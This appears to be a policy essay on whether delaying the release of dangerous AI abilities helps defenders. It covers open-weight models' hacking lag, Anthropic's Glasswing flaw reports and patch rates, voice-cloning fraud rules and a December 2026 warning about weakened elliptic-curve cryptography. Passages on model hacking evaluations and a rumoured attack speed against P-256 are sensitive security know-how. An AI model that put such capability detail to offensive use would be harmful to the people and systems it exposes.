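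*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that the previous generation of open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from that February on short tasks that test one skill at a time. In simulated attacks on whole company networks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on.

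Other estimates are similar. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the February model. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The general lag was therefore not shrinking, although AISI found that the hacking lag was.

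If rivals take five months on average, r is 0.2, and with H at ten times c the formula gives a best delay of eleven and a half months. But the formula is for people who can't see whether anyone has rediscovered their result, and a developer can see a rival's release. As long as H is larger than c, the developer can hold back until the rival's model appears and then reconsider, without committing to a date. Five months of waiting would bring a net benefit of 45c. After the rival's release, withholding the same ability still loses c a month but protects people much less.

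The size of H is also uncertain. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who has argued against banning open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Attackers may need longer than that to put a new model to use, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. But if there is still no such link as time passes, that will be a reason to lower the estimate of H, and with it the estimated value of having kept such models private.

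### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, proposed in 2025 that governments treat this lag as time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she defines the "adaptation buffer" as the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. It is nearly the same as the adaptation period, but it can start earlier, when a forecast becomes clear enough to act on.

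Toner writes that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. What once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments might be able to track the few companies at the frontier. But to stop anyone from obtaining a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, they would have to watch more and more people.

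The comparison is with a world in which nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner would still delay the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, because that lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by letting preparations start sooner. These might include teaching power and water companies what to expect, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large attack. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

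This is a better use of a delay than waiting for a patch that can't exist. The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how long the buffer will last. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking they had assessed. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed to take full control of the target program on any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models managed 20 on average. A bank that read this on 23 July might reasonably have thought it had many months to prepare, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later.

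Anthropic's forecast was also too slow, at least for the first developer to catch up. In early June it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three months later. Closed models are no easier to predict. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so defenders who planned from the trend would have started late. AISI declines to say whether the gap will change.

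Toner concedes much of this. The buffer might be too short, the defences might be too hard to build, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once, Toner is pessimistic about our chances. Toner argues only that using the time well is a better bet than trying to restrict the ability for ever.

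An average lag can also mislead people who are planning defences. Suppose a country needs six months to prepare its hospitals, and the lag is equally likely to be three months or twelve. The average is seven and a half months, which is more than the country needs, but there is a 50% chance that the hospitals will be ready three months too late. If the country can't count on more than three months, it should start with whatever would help most in that time, such as making backups that attackers can't reach, and replace old equipment later.

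## Whether defenders use the waiting time

An adaptation period protects people only if someone builds defences before it ends. Software is the easiest field to check, because researchers usually record when they reported a flaw and when its patch came out.

### Vendors under a deadline

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. They estimated that a vendor without a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was public. If a vendor has the same chance of releasing a patch every day and takes 100 days on average, that increase would cut the average to about 40 days.

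Some of this difference may come from which flaws people chose to publish. The study also measured what vendors did after publication, but researchers set deadlines to make vendors act before publication.

Google Project Zero reports that between February 2015, when it introduced its grace period, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years of reports about the same product.

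Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. The samples were small and the team kept choosing new targets, so part of the fall may be chance. Schoen also suspects that vendors treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than other people's because they know the team will publish. If so, the figures are a poor guide to how vendors handle other people's reports, but the deadline is having the effect Project Zero wants.

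Writing a patch often takes less time than getting it to users. In Schoen's figures, Chrome's developers took about 5 days to write a patch and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, writing a patch took 12 days and releasing it took another 61. A company whose releases are the slow step already has the programmers, and a deadline gives it a reason to release updates more often. But large companies sometimes miss deadlines by a wide margin. Of the flaws Google Project Zero lists as reported in 2025, four took between 148 and 201 days to fix, and three of those were in a component of Google's own Pixel phones.

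### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

Project Zero sent vendors at most a few hundred reports a year. In 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search the code of open-source projects, and sent the projects thousands of reports. Anthropic (2026) counts reports to 680 projects on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November.

| Stage | Number | What Anthropic includes |
|---|---|---|
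| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | The firms judged 6,009 of them real, including some that were already known or that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 that a firm had checked and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, some of which may be false alarms |
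| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the maintainer released a fix after the report, whether or not users have installed it |

On these figures, maintainers have patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported. That probably understates how well they have done, because many reports were recent and some described flaws that didn't exist. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl examined 34 of the 45 reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. If the same share of all the unchecked reports were wrong, about 3,300 of the reported flaws would be genuine, and maintainers would have patched 19 per cent of them. curl may not be typical, but most of the flaws would still be unpatched after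 a correction of this size.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, considers Glasswing a failure so far. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. His figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list where Anthropic posts a coded fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later.

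The ledger understates the number of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the dashboard's 629 includes the 217. In September, Garrity (2026) had himself noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard gave 421 patches. Anthropic's count therefore rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic has generally waited 45 days after a patch before revealing the full details.

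Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the ledger's 1,654 duplicates don't show that other people are finding the flaws first, although Garrity also reads them that way. The repeats are still a problem because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who presumably had to work out that they were the same bug. Garrity offers better evidence of rediscovery with a September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

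Garrity's complaint about deadlines is much stronger. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten flaws that were past the 90-day limit but still unpublished, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He called the following 30 days the real test of whether Anthropic would keep to its policy. Anthropic did not, at least for the serious flaws whose maintainers it gave another 30 days on 16 November.

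The 629 patches are therefore a poor test of whether deadlines work, because for some of these maintainers nothing happened on day 90. The extra 30 days, which end in mid-December, may be a better test. If many patches arrive just before then, the maintainers probably could have fixed the flaws earlier and had no strong reason to hurry. If few arrive, the maintainers may not have had anyone to do the work.

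### More time or more people

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has handled a large number of AI-generated bug reports far better than most open-source projects. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. After seeing a few of Anthropic's reports, Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk, without waiting for Anthropic to check each one. It received 112 reports and fixed most of the bugs in its next release.

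Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of them, more than two fifths of the number of AI-discovered flaws that all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard had fixed by November. Mozilla had no outside deadline for these flaws because it found them itself while testing Mythos Preview.

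Other companies in Project Glasswing also report progress. In a May update, Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its important systems, 400 of them serious, and that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But outsiders can't calculate what share of the flaws the partners have fixed, because the ledger doesn't cover repairs companies make to their own products.

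The same update reports that customers of the Claude Security product used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Maintainers of open-source software had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

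Some software maintainers are short of people, and a longer embargo may not help them. Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week but receives reports of five. In four more weeks she would fix eight, but another 20 reports would arrive. A shorter deadline could change which flaw she fixes first, but she would still fall behind by three a week. She needs another programmer, fewer reports or reports that take less work.

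False alarms make the shortage worse. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that prompting a model for a plausible bug report takes little effort, while most of the work falls on the maintainer who has to answer a wrong one. Severity ratings help volunteers less than they should in deciding what to fix first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found in September that Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high, but the maintainers agreed with those labels for only 51.3 per cent.

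Anthropic is short of people too. It calls human review the "rate limiting step", and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is still limited by how many findings its people can validate. Garrity calculated that, at the pace of the first two months, it would take about 2.4 years to get through the original list of 23,019 candidates. A flaw waiting on that list has no deadline, because nobody has told the maintainer about it.

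Anthropic's new scanner reduces the wait by sending findings directly to maintainers who ask for them, but the maintainers must then check the findings themselves. The shorter deadlines that begin in January do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. This exemption is sensible because a 30-day deadline would press volunteers to investigate reports that might not describe real flaws.

The delay in releasing Mythos Preview gave defenders some useful months. Companies with security staff used them to repair their products. By early September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software, but thousands of candidate flaws were still unreviewed. Another month would have produced more patches, but paying more reviewers and maintainers in April might have produced even more.

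Secrecy can make such a shortage worse by keeping out people who could help, as it did when government laboratories waited years for the botulinum strain.

### Who would receive the notice

Every report in these cases went to someone who could fix the flaw. Google Project Zero sends its reports to the vendor or project responsible for the patch, and by default refuses to share them with other organisations the flaw affects. Under a trial Willis (2025) announced, the team also publishes the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Customers can then ask the vendor what it is doing about the flaw. The vendor knows exactly what Project Zero wants and will look bad if the patch isn't ready by the deadline.

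A deadline is less effective when several companies have to act. Lin, Hassan and Adams, of Queen's University in Canada, studied flaws that affected more than one vendor's products. The last vendor's patch came a median of 35 days after the first, and sometimes more than a year after.

A developer that wants to give 90 days' notice before releasing an excellent voice cloner could ask banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. OpenAI came close to this in March 2024, when it described a voice cloner called Voice Engine but held it back from general release. It encouraged several precautions, including phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, but didn't set a date for them. More than a year later, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint.

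Setting a release date might not have made much difference. When a software vendor ignores a report, the researcher can publish only that vendor's flaw, but OpenAI could not release a voice cloner that worked only against the banks that had done nothing. Each bank could also reason that its own readiness would hardly affect OpenAI's decision, so the threat of release would put little pressure on any of them. And a letter to every bank in the world would still not reach the finance departments and grandparents who act on requests from a familiar voice.

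For persuasive text, the big platforms are the natural recipients of advance notice. There are few of them, so notifying them would be easy, but it is hard to say what they should have ready by the publication date. They could limit how many posts a new account makes or check that reviewers had bought the product, but they can't install a reliable detector for a new model's writing if nobody has built one. OpenAI hoped to let society adapt to GPT-2, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't give anyone in particular a task.

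Standards bodies and governments could also receive a notice. A standards body can define a common method for marking genuine recordings, but it can't require phone makers to use it. A government can order banks or platforms to act, but a developer has little way to pressure a government that does nothing, because publishing the model would mainly hurt the people the government had failed to protect.

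No single party can remove a general ability to attack computers, but attackers use it on particular programs, many of which have a vendor or maintainer. Anthropic used Glasswing to address part of the danger through thousands of ordinary flaw reports, each with a recipient, so the delay could be useful.

Anthropic's advice to everyone else was much less specific. In May it urged organisations to install patches faster and require more than a password to log in. This was good advice, but it gave hospitals and other organisations no deadline, and outsiders had no way to find out which of them had followed it.

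### Making someone responsible

Supporters of delay can reply that when no one is responsible for preparing a defence, regulators or insurers could make someone responsible. For example, no one is responsible by default for fraud that exploits trust in a familiar voice, but the law can make banks pay for the losses. Banks then have a reason to prepare, and the regulator can set a deadline.

Britain has done something like this. From October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money, generally up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. This gives both firms a reason to question a suspicious transfer, whether or not the voice on the phone was real, though the rule doesn't mention any AI model. Banks are well placed to do this because the money passes through them. One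 Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the calls used a cloned voice.

An insurer could do the same by contract, by refusing to cover transfers that staff made without ringing back on a known number. Companies renew their policies regularly, so each would have a deadline for changing its procedures, and the insurer could check whether it had. This would help with fraud involving a faked chief executive, which the British rule mostly leaves out because it protects only consumers, charities and very small businesses.

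These arrangements take time to set up. The British regulator published its policy in June 2023, 16 months before the rule took effect, while Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview kept comparable abilities from the public for less than five months. A regulator that waits for a developer's warning before it starts will therefore probably be too late. It would do better to decide who is responsible for voice fraud before the next voice-cloning tool appears, so that the developer knows whom to warn and the bank already has a reason to take the warning seriously.

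Creating such a party for persuasive text would be much harder. A fraud involves a known sum that a regulator can make somebody repay. If propaganda persuades a few more voters, nobody can say how much harm it did or which platform should pay for it, so an insurer could not price the risk.

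## Whether people can be warned without being given the method

A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity once it knows that convincing voice clones are coming, even if it has no copy of the cloner. If researchers can separate a warning from the method behind it, they can publish the warning at once and the method later or never. NSABB advised something similar in 2011, when it recommended publishing the bird flu results without the methods. In December 2026 two AI companies and the US government tried this approach with the mathematics that protects the internet.

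### The first week of December 2026

Browsers and websites use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check that a site is genuine. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on today's computers. RSA, the older of the two main kinds, relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number. The other kind uses elliptic curves and needs much shorter keys. A big enough quantum computer could break both, so governments and companies have been moving slowly to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different mathematics.

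AI has now given them a second reason to move. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI since the summer that work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

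On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. In a separate statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agencies did not say which algorithms the discoveries had weakened.

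The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

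On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI.

| Question | The companies' answer |
|---|---|
| Are there weaknesses? | Yes, in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Do they affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Which algorithms are weaker? | Withheld |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
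| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with the exact dates withheld |
| Whom did they tell first? | The US government, which they also consulted on what to disclose and when |
| When will they have replaced their own cryptography? | In the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems |

The companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

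A few outsiders had heard more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that his company had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The public therefore has confirmation from someone other than the discoverers and their government, though not from anyone who can show the evidence.

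### Why the repair takes years

Replacing an algorithm is more like changing the locks in Blaze's master-keyed buildings than patching a browser. Good replacements exist, but every website, phone and power-station controller that uses the old algorithm has to switch, and both ends of a connection must support the new one.

*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains one of the hardest parts of the change, which is replacing root certificates. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has vouched for it with a digital signature, and it trusts the authority because of a root certificate that came with the browser. Adding a new root prepares devices for the change but doesn't protect them. If an attacker can forge certificates under the old root, devices are exposed until they stop trusting it. Some equipment may need a new circuit board before it can check its own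 updates with a different algorithm, and equipment bought today may still be running in 20 years.

Hurst's precedent is discouraging. The US government gave federal agencies until December 2009 to add digital signatures to their entries in the internet's address system, and almost seventeen years later some federal domains still have none. The deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography allow for such delays. Otto reports that an executive order this year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its most important systems to finish switching by the start of 2031.

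A company that controls a chokepoint can speed up part of the work. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common elliptic curve. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal. But Chrome will check only the authorities' keys, so websites can keep using P-256 for their own keys.

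Some of the harm can't be repaired, because a new algorithm won't protect messages that were recorded before it was adopted. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This is a good reason to warn people long before the method is safe to publish, since each month without a warning adds to the messages an attacker may one day read.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

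Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, thinks people are confusing the decision about when to reveal the details of an attack with the decision about whether to look for attacks at all. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

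But she opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have publicly tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped looking, somebody else might find the same weakness and tell no one.

The two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives her some support, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. The NSA's reported request also has a rationale, since a company that doesn't look for attacks has none for a spy to steal. But that seems a better argument for guarding the laboratories than for stopping the work, because defenders can't prepare for a weakness that only their enemies know about.

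Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, want to keep testing their models. Outside cryptographers can't scrutinise an attack they haven't seen, which is a harder problem for all of them. Neither company has said when it will publish the methods, or what would have to happen first, so the delay lacks the agreed endpoint that NSABB asked for.

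### A warning that names no algorithm

According to Hurst, the agencies did not say which algorithms the findings affect, how much security those algorithms have lost, or what an attack would cost. Defenders need these facts to decide what to replace first.

Suppose a hospital can afford to replace only one of two systems this year. The link that carries patient records uses P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the system staff use to log in from home uses RSA. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, which gives the hospital no reason to choose one over the other. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably the problem and that RSA might be adequate for now. On this advice, the hospital should replace the patient records link first.

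Hurst thinks people don't need to settle the question, because everyone has to move to post-quantum cryptography anyway and should have started years ago. He is right that the hospital has to make that change eventually, but he doesn't help it choose what to replace first.

The silence also led people to suspect the wrong thing. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Otto's report on the NSA's notice linked the notice to that research. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the replacement was the weak part and put off the move the NSA was urging. On 5 December the companies said the notice and the research were unrelated. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) observes that, in the meantime, people had read the same notice as meaning that all cryptography was broken, that everything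 was fine, or that it depended.

Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to verify who may spend a coin. Its price fell to a two-year low as the warning spread, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets, untouched since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to a more secure type of address within hours of the warning. The researcher Justin Drake told anyone holding less than $10 million to do nothing and to beware of scams. That was sound advice if an attack costs millions, but the agencies hadn't said what an attack would cost, so small savers couldn't tell whether to believe him.

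Vagueness probably didn't cause the whole fall. If Bitcoin's signatures are weaker than people thought, some selling was sensible, and an official notice that named elliptic curves might have caused more selling.

### Proving a finding without explaining it

People who hear a warning without evidence have to decide whether to believe it. Project Zero relies on its reputation to be believed. Under Reporting Transparency, its 2025 trial of early alerts, the team names the vendor and product but withholds technical details and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

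Willis started the trial because many products contain parts from other companies. A chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their updates. Phone makers who see the alert know to ask for the fix, and customers can see how long the fix takes to reach them. Willis thinks the alert gives attackers little useful information, since everybody expects complicated software to have flaws. That argument doesn't apply to cryptography, where the existence of a weakness is itself new information.

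Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that an alert with no severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. An alert by itself is not proof, but Project Zero publishes the details later, so people can then check whether the alert was justified.

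A hash commitment proves only that a particular text existed by a particular date. A researcher can publish a hash of the text today and the text itself in a year, and anyone can then run the hash function on the text and compare the results. Nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the hash, or to find a second text with the same hash. Even a small change to the text produces a different hash. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The researchers who broke the Megamos car chip made a hash commitment in 2013 when they published a hash of their paper.

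The hashed text must be hard to guess. If a researcher commits only to the name of a broken algorithm, a rival can hash the names of well-known algorithms and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text prevents this. In its ledger of software flaws, Anthropic commits to a document that includes technical details and the steps for reproducing the flaw. At first, the public sees only the hash and its date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and names the project when the disclosure window closes.

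A hash doesn't show that a text is true or that its author was first. A dishonest researcher could commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so even a withdrawn finding leaves a trace. Anthropic and OpenAI published no hash with their December statement. A hash of a full description would have revealed almost nothing, and would later have let people check that the companies had what they said they had.

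A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that a claim is true without showing why. Suppose Ben can't tell red from green, and Ana wants to convince him that two otherwise identical pens are different colours. Ben puts the pens behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which pen is red. Goldwasser helped to invent such proofs in the 1980s, and cryptographers can now build them for a very wide range of claims that a computer can check.

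Google reportedly used a zero-knowledge proof in 2026 to support its estimate of what a quantum attack on encryption would require, without publishing the attack. Such a proof can show that somebody has a working design of a stated size, but not when anyone will have a quantum computer able to run it. The claim also has to be public, so if Anthropic proved that it could break an elliptic curve faster than anyone expected, everyone would learn that elliptic curves were the weak part. The two companies wanted to hide the target of an attack as well as the method.

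### When the warning is most of the secret

The main objection to any warning is that people who know something is possible also know it is worth looking for. Defenders need to know which algorithm to replace, but a rival could use the same information to choose what to attack. In December the guesses narrowed within a week, as a timeline in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) partly shows.

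| Date | What outsiders learned or guessed |
|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, and names four fields |
| 2 December | The NSA lists types of algorithm that operators should look for, and Valsorda infers the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves are weak |
| 3 December | Google singles out P-256, and Schneier passes on a tip that somebody has broken it |
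| 5 December | A rumour gives the size of the weakness |

None of this is confirmed. Hurst points out that the NSA already recommended larger curves, so its list might have looked the same without a new attack. Cryptographers also call an algorithm "broken" when it is weaker than they had believed, even if hardly anyone has the resources to attack it.

*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes the last rumour, that an elliptic-curve key of N bits provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. Each extra bit of security doubles the work an attacker has to do. A 256-bit key would provide about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so an attack would take trillions of times less work. Cook roughly estimates that the energy would still cost about $100 million, which would fit the agencies' claim that the threat is not immediate and widespread. If the rumour is true,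 a rival now knows what to attack and how fast the attack should run, and the speed may hint at the technique.

There is little evidence on how much such hints help. On 4 December int08h knew of no public paper explaining the attack, but it was too soon for that to mean much. A hostile government that worked out the attack also wouldn't publish it. Several groups copied GPT-2 within months of its announcement, but they also had OpenAI's paper to work from.

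An older case from cryptography offers evidence on both sides. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleagues knew this was possible, yet it took them more than three years to find a practical method. But Clifford Cocks, the new recruit who found it, did so soon after hearing of the idea, and he might never have looked otherwise.

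A warning can be worth giving even if it helps attackers. Suppose attackers would take 20 months on average to find a weakness unaided, and replacing the algorithm takes 24 months (both numbers are invented). Without a warning, defenders start only when the attacks do and are exposed for 24 months. A warning that gives attackers no help cuts the average exposure to 10 months. If the warning makes attackers three times as likely to find the weakness in any month, the average exposure is about 17 months, still less than 24, though the attacks begin sooner. But if the defenders would have started today without the warning, that help to attackers raises the average exposure from 10 months to 17. In December many organisations had already begun to migrate, so the warning does more good than harm only if it makes them migrate considerably faster.

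A warning gives away more when it leaves less work for someone who hears it. A person who learns that a browser has a flaw still has millions of lines of code to search. The Paraphrase team's finding about ricin left only a few hours' work for someone with the right tools. With AI, more warnings are becoming as revealing as the Paraphrase team's, because a rival can name the problem to a capable model and have it do the searching.

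Announcing that an AI model has a new ability may tell rivals a lot, because they often know roughly how to build the model and doubt only whether it would be worth the money. Banks can at least take precautions when they hear about a voice cloner, whereas news of a model that writes persuasive text would mostly encourage rivals.
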